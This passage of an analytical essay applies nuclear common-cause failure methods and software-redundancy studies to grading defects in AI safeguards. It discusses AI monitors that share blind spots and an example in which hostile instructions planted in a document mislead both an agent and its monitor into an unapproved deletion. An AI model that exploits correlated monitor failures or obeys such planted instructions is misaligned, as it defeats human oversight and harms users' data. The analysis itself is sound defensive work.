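Trains count as diverse if analysts do not consider them susceptible to common-cause failure, so the credit of 4 depends on judgement rather than a measured rate. Even if only one failure in 100 has a shared cause, the pair fails about 1 time in 5,000, twice as often as independent safeguards would. To show that the share is below one in 100, someone would have to observe several hundred failures of one safeguard and check each time whether the other had failed too.

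The tables allowed only for the ordinary chance of a shared failure that nobody had seen. If inspectors found evidence of one, they had to include it in their description of the finding, and the affected trains lost their credit. Similarly, a developer who finds that two monitors missed the same attack should stop using the general figure for pairs of monitors.

### Cases that are hard for every safeguard

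Two safeguards can also fail together without sharing a part or a designer, because the same cases are hard for both. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer. Supporters of the technique hoped that the programs would fail independently.

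Eckhardt and Lee imagined all the programs that some population of programmers might write for one specification. The difficulty of an input, *θ*, is the share of those programs that would fail on it. If somebody picks two programs at random, each fails on that input with probability *θ*, and both fail with probability *θ*². Averaging over the inputs that arrive in use gives

mean joint failure = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

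The average of *θ* is the probability that a single program fails on demand, so the squared term is the probability that two programs both fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. So, on average, separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers have never met.

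A coin example in the same paper helps explain this. Two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and each condition holds half the time. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26 rather than 0.25, because tails on one coin makes it more likely that the second condition holds.

The effect is larger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few hard cases. If two monitors always catch nine attacks out of ten and each independently misses a tenth of the rest, each misses 1 attack in 100 overall. Both miss the same attack with probability 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, which is ten times the figure for independence and close to the result for a beta factor of 0.1. A third monitor from the same population would reduce the joint misses to 1 in 10,000, a much larger reduction than under a shared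 cause. If every monitor instead missed the same 1 attack in 100, a third would not help. Each monitor's overall miss rate is the same in both examples, so an owner can't use it to tell which situation applies.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they used invented distributions. In one, no program failed on about 99 per cent of inputs, and only a tenth of the programs failed on even the hardest inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would have failed on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Because difficulty varied, it took 17 programs to do as well. In another example, the best number of programs was seven. Adding more made the system worse because more than half the population of programs failed on some inputs, and a larger vote was more likely to go wrong on those inputs. This problem with majority voting doesn't arise if each safeguard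 can block the harm by itself, although an extra safeguard may still add very little.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs that might have been chosen, and a particular pair can do better. Eckhardt and Lee mention two programs that never fail on the same input. An owner who already has two monitors can learn more by running both on the same attacks than by calculating how a typical pair would do.

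Choosing different methods on purpose can improve the odds. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, and found that this made simultaneous failure less likely. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, *θ*ₐ for one and *θ*ᵦ for the other, so the average of a square becomes the average of a product:

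mean joint failure = average of *θ*ₐ × average of *θ*ᵦ + covariance of *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ.

A covariance can be negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose half of all attacks are in ordinary text and half are in program code. One monitor misses 18 in 1,000 text attacks and 2 in 1,000 code attacks, and the other has the reverse rates. Each monitor misses 1 attack in 100 overall, but both miss the same attack only about 1 time in 28,000.

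This kind of diversity depends on which cases each safeguard handles poorly. Buying monitors from two companies will not help much if both perform poorly on long records. Repairs can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Similarly, retraining two monitors on the same known attacks may improve both but make their remaining misses overlap more.

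### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The models show that separately written programs could fail together, but not how often real ones do. That frequency mattered in practice by the mid-1980s, when the Airbus A310 used a pair of programs to control its slats and flaps and Swedish State Railways used pairs for signals. Some engineers argued that voting among programs would allow each one to be less reliable, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

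*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with programs written by AI models. In the original, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, read simulated radar points, checked them against 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed.

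The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each received 15 sets of test data with the right answers, and each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, so that the acceptance test would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

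Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together. The count of 1,255 was about 100 standard deviations above the expected value, so the evidence against independence was much stronger than the 99 per cent confidence level at which Knight and Leveson rejected it.

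The third Virginia program failed 2,297 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about two of the million cases, but both failed on 325. Someone using the Virginia program as a backup for the Irvine one would have expected it to fail about 1 time in 435, but it failed about 1 time in 3 on the cases where the Irvine program was wrong.

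Most of the faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The two programs handled the mistake differently, so comparing their code might not have revealed the connection.

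About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offered several explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. Or a compiler or a test may catch one person's slips more easily than widely shared misconceptions, leaving the shared faults behind. The second explanation would be a problem for anyone who relies on testing to make two safeguards independent.

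Knight and Leveson's paper answered several objections they expected. The programmers were students, but many had worked professionally, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The shared faults they had analysed all occurred at both universities, which counts against the objection that the students thought alike because of where they studied. They also defended the value of a million tests on the grounds that each represented an unusual radar event. If one such event occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years.

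Other objections are harder to answer. The programs had only between 327 and 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They also counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results was wrong, although only one result was the decision to launch and the rest were intermediate steps. Two programs that failed on the same case could have got different steps wrong, or might both have made the right decision. The tenfold excess therefore can't serve as a general beta factor for software. It is still strong evidence that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, which is all the experiment set out to test. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than they would be if their failures were independent, not that they are useless.

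Reactor regulators have been cautious about software for similar reasons. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* covers common-cause failures caused by latent design defects in digital safety systems. Applicants had to analyse each postulated shared failure for each accident. In a later policy paper, NRC staff noted that these rules did not provide for using risk estimates to decide whether the most important systems needed diverse automatic functions.

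### What one failure implies for its siblings

Finding a defect in one safeguard is also evidence about the others of its kind. Take the pair with a failure on demand of 0.01 each and a beta factor of 0.1. One of them has failed, and nobody knows why. With probability 0.1 the cause is shared, and the sibling fails too. Otherwise the sibling still has its own separate chance of failing. The NRC formula adds the two:

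sibling's failure on demand = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

It has risen from 0.01 to about 0.11, although nothing has happened to the sibling. Only the analyst's knowledge has changed.

The chance that backups fail together can change the significance grade. Suppose a reactor loses outside power 0.03 times a year and has two identical diesel generators. If both fail, a different kind of safeguard remains, with a 0.01 probability of failing on demand. One generator has a flaw that would have made it fail if needed at any time during the past year. The table gives the resulting increase in risk, measured in core damage accidents per million years.

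| What the analyst assumes about the second generator | Its failure on demand | Risk increase | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw tells us nothing about it | 0.01 | 2.7 | White |
| It may share the cause | 0.109 | 32 | Yellow |
| It certainly shares the cause | 1 | 300 | Red |

NRC analysts normally use the middle row, even if the second generator then passes a test. They have often debated this with the plant owners' analysts. According to the NRC, owners have spent considerable resources trying to show that no shared failure was possible, often by testing the other equipment or pointing to differences in small parts. If the owners are right, the usual method overstates the risk. The NRC published a draft of its position in 2011, revised it substantially after comments, and issued the final version in 2018.

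Three diesel generator cases show what the two sides disagree about.

- A generator failed to start because paint had stuck two fuel rods in place. Nobody had recently painted the other generator.
- A generator leaked oil from a plastic shipping plug that workers should have replaced with a metal cap. The other four generators had metal caps.
- A rubber coupling cracked and made a generator vibrate severely. Inspectors found similar cracks in the others and declared a second generator inoperable. The owner had seen such cracks 20 years earlier and had not treated them as a sign of damage.

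In the first two cases, the NRC traces the failure to a broader lapse, though an owner could reasonably call it a one-off. Nobody had checked that the painted generator still worked after maintenance, and the same omission after another job could have disabled its partner. The missing cap also went unnoticed when the parts arrived, and all five generators relied on the same ordering process. The NRC therefore considers it luck that only one generator failed.

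The NRC also argues against giving credit for a passed test. A sibling with a 0.109 probability of failure on demand will still pass about nine tests out of ten, so a pass is likely even if the danger is real. The method also treats every observed failure as certain but every success as something that could have failed. If it treated successes as certain too, any event that did not end in core damage would have a risk of zero.

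This is a good reason not to set the sibling's probability to zero after a passed test, but a weaker reason for refusing to lower it at all. A passed test rules out some ways of failing, and knowing that nobody painted the second generator rules out another. The 0.109 figure also comes from an average over past failures of many kinds, and the NRC accepts that this average may be too high or too low for a particular cause. It is probably too high for the paint and too low for the cracked couplings. The agency has sponsored research into separate figures for different causes, which could raise or lower a grade. Until analysts have those figures, it prefers an imprecise adjustment to none, because it thinks leaving the sibling at 0.01 would always understate the risk.

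An analyst may depart from the rule if the model has grouped components that differ, if the model can represent the shared cause directly, or if an owner has an unusual defence that past data do not reflect. Having different staff maintain each train doesn't count as unusual, because plants have done that for years and the data already include its effect. The adjustment also covers only failures within one group of similar components. Poor maintenance could affect pumps and valves in several systems, but analysts lack the data to estimate that, so the calculation can also understate the risk.

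When a learned safeguard fails, the cause is usually unknown. A technician can find paint on a rod, but a developer whose monitor has missed an attack often can't say what in its weights was responsible. Other monitors with the same base model or training data then deserve less trust until somebody has tested them on similar attacks. The more broadly the developer describes the cause, the more safeguards the developer should doubt. The incomplete permission rule could be described as one missing line, which gives no reason to doubt any other safeguard. It is probably better to say that nobody updates the safety settings when engineers add a tool, which is a reason to doubt every safeguard that has such settings.

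### Initiating events that disable a backup

An event that could start an accident can also degrade a system meant to deal with it. Kulig, Tomic and Nyman (2007), in *Identification of Common Cause Initiating Events Using the NEA IRS Database*, searched international reports from nuclear plants for such events. A break in the reactor's cooling circuit, for example, may damage the emergency cooling system directly. A fire can have the same effect indirectly, by shutting down the reactor and destroying equipment needed afterwards.

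This search and an earlier study together covered events from 1980 to late 2006. Most events in the database were already accident precursors, but relatively few were cases in which the initiating event also degraded a safeguard. This happened mainly through shared support systems, especially electrical power and the instruments and controls. Fires, floods, water sprays and steam jets also caused it, because they affect whatever is in the same area. Kulig and colleagues warn that risk models usually treat the initiating event and the safeguards as independent, and that a hidden link between them can cause the risk to be considerably underestimated.

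For an AI agent, such a link could be a document. Suppose nine out of ten attempts at a wrongful deletion are the agent's own mistakes, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those. The tenth attempt follows hostile instructions in a document that the monitor also reads. The instructions tell any reader to treat the deletion as approved, and the monitor misses half of these attempts. Its overall failure on demand is

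0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059,

about six times the figure for ordinary mistakes. An analyst who had measured the monitor only on ordinary mistakes would use 0.01 and miss most of the danger. It would be better to enter the planted instructions as an initiating event of their own, with a separate failure on demand for each safeguard.

Chemical plants often use a simpler method called layer of protection analysis, which gives a safeguard credit only if it is independent. A safeguard counts as a separate layer only if it would still work after the initiating event and the failure of every other layer counted. By this test, the permission rule and a monitor that uses the rule's list of tools are one layer. A monitor that the planted instructions can mislead would receive little or no credit against them.

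### Defects that screening would discard

Dependence between backups can lower the estimated risk increase. If a flaw disables one generator and the cause is certainly not shared, the risk with the flaw depends only on the remaining safeguards. The possibility of a shared failure raises the baseline risk, so subtracting the baseline gives a slightly smaller increase. For each loss of power, the chance that both generators fail rises by about 0.0089 instead of 0.0099. The serious errors come from assuming that the remaining safeguards are independent of each other, or that a defect in one safeguard has no bearing on the rest.

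Suppose a developer finds that an agent's permission rule has been defective for two months. The agent attempts a wrongful deletion more than once in ten years, which gives the defect the letter A. Three copies of one monitor remain as backups, each with a credit of 2. If the developer adds the credits, the total is 6 and the defect is green, but with the NRC's credit for identical trains, the total is 3 and the defect is red. The actual risk may be higher still, because copies with the same weights and inputs might warrant no more credit than a single monitor.

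Screening should treat copies of a safeguard as dependent unless somebody has tested them on the same cases and found that they rarely fail together. If the developer wrongly treats independent monitors as dependent, the defect goes on to a fuller analysis, where somebody can measure how often the monitors miss the same attacks and lower the grade. The opposite mistake lets the defect leave the process as green without that measurement.

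## How well has grading worked on real design defects?

Nobody can check the NRC's grades by counting accidents, because a red defect may add little more than 1 chance in 10,000 of core damage a year. The 95 reactors in the NRC's oversight programme would together need more than a century to run for 10,000 reactor-years. The evidence on how well grading works is therefore indirect, and comes from old event reports, a test of the screening questions, and a few cases in which a hidden flaw caused an accident or nearly did.

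### What the plants reported

The most detailed evidence is in *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, an NRC study by Lloyd, Boardman and Pullani. A design-basis issue is, roughly, a condition in which a plant does not match the design that its safety analysis assumes. American plants reported more than 3,100 of them from 1985 to 1997. The analysts read every event report for 1997, counting each report once for every reactor it applied to, and found that 563 of 1,975 involved a design-basis issue.

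Most of these defects were old. Seventy per cent of the 563 reports cited an error from the time of the plant's original licensing. Procedures were the next most common cause, at 28 per cent, and only 14 per cent of reports cited a later modification. A report could cite several causes. At a plant licensed before 1975, an original error had gone unnoticed for more than 20 years.

The analysts then screened 449 of the reports with an early version of the NRC's phase 1. They compared each defect with a list of the equipment that matters most at a typical reactor and the accidents in which it matters. They called a defect potentially risk significant if it affected listed equipment in a relevant way, and 99 defects (22 per cent) did. None had coincided with a real need for the equipment. Thirteen involved an actual failure or loss of performance, and the other 86 would have caused trouble only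 in particular circumstances. The analysts expected fuller analysis to clear most of the 99, because the list included equipment that is important at only some plants.

The analysis left out the other 114 reports, which concerned earthquakes or fire, because the methods for estimating those risks were too uncertain. These were a fifth of the year's design defects, and there is no reason to assume they were minor. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Significance Determination Process* (2002) notes that fires inside a plant can considerably affect its risk.

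### Rare among defects, common among precursors

Only three of the 563 reports, about 0.5 per cent, met the threshold for a precursor. But American plants had only five precursors from all causes in 1997, so design defects were involved in three of the five. Very few design defects are serious, but there are so many that they can still account for a large share of serious cases.

The other 1,412 reports included two precursors, or 0.14 per cent, so a report of a design defect was nearly four times as likely to be a precursor as any other report. But five precursors are too few to support a strong conclusion. If precursors fell at random among the reports, at least three of the five would involve design defects about one year in seven. The share was lower over a longer period, with design defects involved in three of the 14 precursors between 1992 and 1997 that reached 1 in 10,000.

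The 1997 figures show why a screening step is better judged by how many of the rare serious cases it keeps than by how often it is right. A screen that called every design defect harmless would have been right 99.5 per cent of the time but would have missed most of the year's precursors. The analysts' screen did well at keeping serious cases. It set aside 78 per cent of the defects, and all three precursors were among the 99 it kept. That left 33 candidates for full analysis per precursor.

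Inspectors who ranked plants by their number of defects would have focused on the wrong ones. Crystal River 3 in Florida reported 93 design-basis issues from 1990 to 1997, more than any other reactor, but none was a precursor. Haddam Neck in Connecticut reported 36, and three of them were precursors.

The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, read a draft of the study and found it reassuring. They concluded in a letter to the agency's chairman, *Causes and Significance of Design Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000), that "the risk contribution of design faults revealed by operational experience is limited". They proposed narrowing the criteria for reporting design defects, which they thought would save effort without affecting safety. They also wanted the data to influence how the NRC reviews risk assessments.

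The first conclusion fits the 0.5 per cent but does not account for the three in five, and it covers only the defects that somebody had found. Dropping reports, as proposed, is harmless if the new criteria can separate the three serious defects from the other 560 before anyone has analysed them, but the study's own screen could only narrow them down to 99.

### Inspectors find defects where they look

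Reports of design-basis issues rose from 194 in 1995 to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997 because owners and inspectors looked harder, not because the plants had become that much worse. Design problems had come to light at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and elsewhere in 1995, and in October 1996 the NRC wrote to all owners asking how they kept their plants in line with their designs.

The same pattern appears across plants. For 1995–1997, NRC analysts found a correlation of 0.73 between the hours that inspectors spent on a plant's engineering and the number of design-basis issues it reported, excluding sites with five or fewer reports. Some of this correlation probably arises because the NRC also sent more inspectors to plants where problems had turned up. But individual cases suggest that the thoroughness of inspection strongly affects how many issues are reported. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts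 reported 21 issues in eight years, 17 of them in 1997, and many of those came directly from one thorough inspection. Of the 20 plants that reported none in 1997, 13 had received less than the median amount of engineering inspection, and many had designs similar to those of plants that did report defects.

A low defect count may therefore mean only that nobody has searched. It can also make a careless owner look better than a careful one. Plants often reported more defects after a thorough inspection, and the NRC then tended to lower their engineering ratings.

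Search effort also makes the study's most encouraging trend harder to interpret. The share of reported design defects that were precursors fell from about 8 per cent in 1991 to 0.5 per cent in 1997. The analysts suggest that years of reviews had already found many of the worst defects. Plants may also have begun to report many more trivial ones. Extra trivial reports can't fully explain the decline, because the number of precursors of all kinds also dropped, from 28 in 1990 to five in 1997, although changes in the selection rules and risk models account for some of that drop.

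### A test of the screening questions

NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020) describes how NRC staff, while designing the colour system, checked whether its phase 1 questions would wrongly discard a serious case. The staff applied the questions to the thirteen of the fourteen 1996 precursors that had arisen while the reactor was running, seven of them initiating events and six of them cases of unavailable safety equipment. The questions sent all thirteen on for fuller evaluation.

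This is a good result from a small test. A screen that misses one serious case in five would still catch all thirteen about 5 per cent of the time. Another screening process had already picked out these thirteen cases, so the test could not reveal a kind of defect that both processes miss.

The precursor program had at least one such blind spot. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, writes that in the late 1990s its staff recognised that the long absence of one key component could matter even if there were enough backups. They changed the automated search of event reports to catch such cases. The lists for 1996 and 1997 may therefore have left out some latent defects.

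The NRC has since reworded some questions and added others, but in 2020 it did not think the changes were large enough to justify repeating the test. Its staff can still order a full evaluation of a finding that has screened as green if they suspect it matters. Fully analysing a random sample of green findings would be a stronger test, since it could uncover mistakes nobody suspected.

### Precursors in the past decade

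Most event reports still turn out to be minor. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the initial screening set aside 141. Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding for which the plant had filed no event report, so screening event reports alone would have missed it.

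Eight of the ten precursors were equipment faults that had lasted between 92 days and a year. The other two were initiating events at the South Texas plant. Inspection findings graded above green supplied eight of the ten, and the program's own analyses supplied two. Because the colour grades and the precursor program share much of their evidence, agreement between them is weak support for either.

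Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began, and takes the absence of rising trends as a sign that oversight works. But emergency diesel generators accounted for 16 precursors in the last three of those years, which equals the worst three-year total on record. Comparisons over longer periods are also doubtful. Sattison warned against reading overall risk trends from the program's reports because its selection rules and models had changed so much.

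The NRC released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026. The agency separately assessed plant performance for 2025 and placed 90 of 95 reactors in its best category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The other five each had one or two issues of low safety significance to resolve.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

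In spring 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. Water was leaking out at less than a gallon a minute. That August the NRC told the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes, but it let some reactors run for more than a year before inspection. It reasoned that emergency systems could more than replace the water lost through even a large leak. Lochbaum (2015) describes what happened next at Davis-Besse in Ohio in *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems*.

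In 2002 the Davis-Besse lid turned out to have a cavity where water from a cracked tube had eaten through six inches of steel over an estimated six years. Only the quarter-inch stainless steel lining still held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that the lining could have broken after as little as two more months of operation. The NRC graded the damage red and fined the owner $5.45 million, still its largest fine as of 2015.

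This defect increased the frequency of an initiating event, a large loss of cooling water, rather than disabling a safeguard, and no table of past failures could supply the new frequency. The NRC gives Davis-Besse as an example of a finding for which staff had to use judgement. The exposure time was also hard to set, because the danger grew over about six years as erosion thinned the lid until it had almost gone.

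However, analysts did not need a precise frequency to grade the defect red, and could have disagreed tenfold about the number while still agreeing on the grade. Suppose, for illustration, that emergency cooling would fail in 1 of every 100 such breaks. The defect would then be red if the lining had more than a 1 in 100 chance of breaking within the year. Given the Oak Ridge estimate, it would be hard to argue that the chance was lower.

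### Two white defects that make a red

Davis-Besse had a second hidden defect. After a large leak, emergency pumps reuse the water that collects in a pit below the reactor. The owner had used unsuitable paint and coatings inside the building. A jet of escaping water could have stripped them off and washed them into the pit, where they might have blocked the supply to the pumps. The NRC graded this defect yellow.

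Lochbaum, then a nuclear engineer at the campaigning group Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that the NRC considered each problem as if the other did not exist. It tolerated possible blockages because a large pipe break was unlikely, and it tolerated cracked tubes because emergency cooling was reliable. He accepts that either argument would have been sound for a plant with only that defect.

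In a hypothetical example, one defect makes a large leak 100 times as frequent, and another makes emergency cooling 100 times as likely to fail.

| Defects present | Leaks per year | Failure on demand of cooling | Core damage accidents per million years | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/10,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.1 | – |
| Weak lid only | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 10 | White |
| Bad coatings only | 1/10,000 | 1/10 | 10 | White |
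| Both | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1,000 | Red |

Each defect alone adds 9.9 accidents per million years. Adding the two gives about 20, which would be graded yellow, but the true increase is 50 times larger because the effects multiply. Adding up a plant's separate grades therefore cannot correct the error.

The NRC's best reply is that its precursor analysts do calculate such combinations. Hunter's team searched the event reports for faults that overlapped in time with the ones under review. But that analysis happens after the event, and Lochbaum objects to how long the agency lets a reactor run with a known defect. He proposes requiring a new problem to be fixed sooner at a reactor with a dozen other unresolved problems than at a reactor with none. His proposal is arithmetically sound, at least for defects that affect the same accident.

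### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes similar estimates for aircraft. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Suspicion fell on MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. The FAA issued a safety directive on 7 November and then assessed the risk of further crashes, using what FlightGlobal calls its "Transport Aircraft Risk Assessment Methodology".

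A House committee released the FAA's analysis in December 2019. The FAA predicted at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the software, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The pilots were the backup, and the FAA assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would react successfully within ten seconds, according to Polek's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). A reactor safeguard that failed once in 100 demands would get a mitigation credit of 2.

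The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing reworked the software. It grounded the fleet only after a second one crashed, within five months of the first. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, accused the agency of having "rolled the dice on the safety of the traveling public" (quoted in PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*, 2019).

Fifteen predicted crashes may seem impossible to square with a decision to keep flying. The exposure time probably explains much of it. Suppose that each aircraft flies for 30 years and that 400 were in service at the time. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about 1 crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. For 400 aircraft over five months, the expected number is then

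400 × 5/12 × 1/10,000 = 0.017,

or about a 1 in 60 chance of another crash before the repair. Somebody could regard that as tolerable for a short time, though few passengers would.

The result depends almost entirely on how often pilots fail to handle the emergency. If one crew in 100 fails, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 emergencies over the life of the fleet. If half of all crews failed, the same emergencies would cause 750 crashes, with 0.87 expected in the first five months, so a second crash before the repair would have been more likely than not. One further crash cannot establish the true failure rate, but it is a strong reason to doubt an estimate that made it so improbable.

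There was also reason to doubt the ten seconds. One section of the House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* concerns a ten-second "catastrophic" test scenario by Boeing's own test pilot. The pilots were not an independent backup either, because the fault that pushed the nose down could also startle and confuse them.

Congress ordered an outside review of the FAA's method. A National Academies panel made 13 recommendations for improving it, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel, so the review did not establish why the agency had assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly.

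### Design errors that the models leave out

Lochbaum (2000), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, objects that the risk models behind the grades assume a plant's design is completely adequate, although the NRC had documented 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994. He quotes a 1999 meeting at which Ashok Thadani, the NRC's director of research, agreed that the models did not deal with design failures and called this "a recognized weakness". Thadani defended the omission by arguing that a design error is not a random event. A plant either has one or does not, so he thought a probabilistic method could not handle it.

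That defence is not convincing, because an analyst can estimate how likely a safeguard is to have a hidden flaw without knowing whether it has one. Suppose a safeguard fails at random once in 1,000 times, and there is also a 1 in 100 chance that an undiscovered flaw makes it useless. The probability that it fails when needed is then about 0.011, eleven times the figure for random failures alone. If a defect elsewhere leaves this as the only working safeguard, counting only random failures makes the estimated risk increase eleven times too low, even after subtracting the baseline, which is enough to change the colour.

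The main difficulty is estimating the size of the correction. If undiscovered defects resemble the ones in the 1997 reports, nearly all are harmless and the correction is small. The advisory committee in effect concluded this. But tests and routine work reveal some flaws much more easily than others, so the remaining ones may include some that only a real accident would expose.

Lochbaum also found that owners' models produced very different risk estimates for nearly identical plants. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri share a design and have an electrical room with the same number. Their owners estimated that a flood there was one-tenth as likely to lead to core damage at Wolf Creek as at Callaway, a difference the width of a whole colour band. The NRC's own models should make grades more consistent between plants, although the agency checks them against the owners' models.

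The models may also underestimate human error, as the FAA did. Researchers at a national laboratory in Idaho studied 20 events at nuclear plants and attributed over 90 per cent of their importance, on average, to human performance. In plant risk assessments the share was 5 to 8 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because something had already gone wrong in all 20 events. But the researchers found that the models left out most of the human factors that had mattered in those events.

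### Slow and negotiable grades

A grade above green brings more inspections and bad publicity, so owners have good reason to contest it. The NRC lets them submit more information before it sets the final colour. An official told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that 30 to 40 per cent of findings first graded above green later moved down. One critic told the auditors that the NRC was "negotiating" with owners and "losing". Another said that changing colours on appeal looked like "collusion, political intimidation, or incompetence".

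The reductions alone don't prove any of that, because the phase 2 tables were deliberately cautious and a more exact analysis should lower many grades. In the first year of the colour system, all 11 reactor safety findings that went through phase 2 went on to phase 3, which made two green and left nine above green. Owners also know their plants better than inspectors do. The concern is that the new information comes only from owners, who will look for a spare pump that the NRC forgot to count but have little reason to point out a weakness that it missed. The final grades may therefore be too low even if every submission is accurate.

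The auditors recommended fixing or abolishing phase 2 and making decisions faster. They also reported that staff, owners and outside groups all thought the colour system was better than the one it replaced. Recent cases still show delays. When Hunter published the 2024 results in April 2025, the figures for two precursors from October 2024 remained preliminary. The owner can repair a defect without waiting for its grade, so a late grade does not necessarily leave a plant in danger, but it delays the extra inspections that might find other defects.

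A diesel generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023 shows the limits of a negotiable grade. The NRC had provisionally graded it above green for both reactors. After reviewing the owner's evaluation, the agency decided that no performance deficiency had caused the failure, and the finding lapsed. The precursor analysts then calculated the risk anyway and put the increase in the probability of core damage at 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other, both well above the limit for green.

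## How are safety defects in deployed AI systems graded today?

People already rate AI safety problems in several ways, but seldom by the risk that a defect adds. Some ratings measure a model's capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had preliminary evidence in August that its Astra model might meet that threshold. A developer can use such a finding to decide how strong the safeguards need to be, but not to determine whether one of them is broken. Other ratings measure harm already done, so they miss defects that haven't yet caused any. The agent with the incomplete permission rule might run on a model of modest ability and have deleted nothing so far. Both kinds of rating would then be low until it deleted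 something.

### Scores for software flaws

Security teams mostly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. Version 3.1 shows the arithmetic most plainly. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, the score is the sum of two parts:

exploitability = 8.22 × route × difficulty × privileges × user action

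impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*))

The analyst looks up a number for each factor, such as 0.85 for an attack over a network or 0.2 for one that needs physical contact. *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56.

Suppose an outsider can make the agent delete files by planting instructions in a document. The attack comes over a network (0.85), is easy (0.77), needs no privileges (0.85) and works only if a user asks the agent to read the document (0.62). It destroys data without revealing any, so *C* is 0 and the other two impact values are each 0.56. The score is 2.835 + 5.177 = 8.012, which CVSS rounds up to 8.1, or "high".

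That score would be the same however often such documents arrived, whatever share of attempts a monitor stopped, and however long the gap had been there. Version 4.0, from 2023, replaced the formula with expert rankings of 270 groups of flaws. It lets analysts adjust the score if attackers are already using a flaw or if local protections make it harder to reach, but neither adjustment is a frequency or a probability of failure. FIRST warns that the basic score measures severity, not risk. It also runs EPSS, a separate system that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a publicly catalogued flaw in the next 30 days. This is close to the frequency of an initiating event, but a gap in one company's permission rule would not be in the catalogue.

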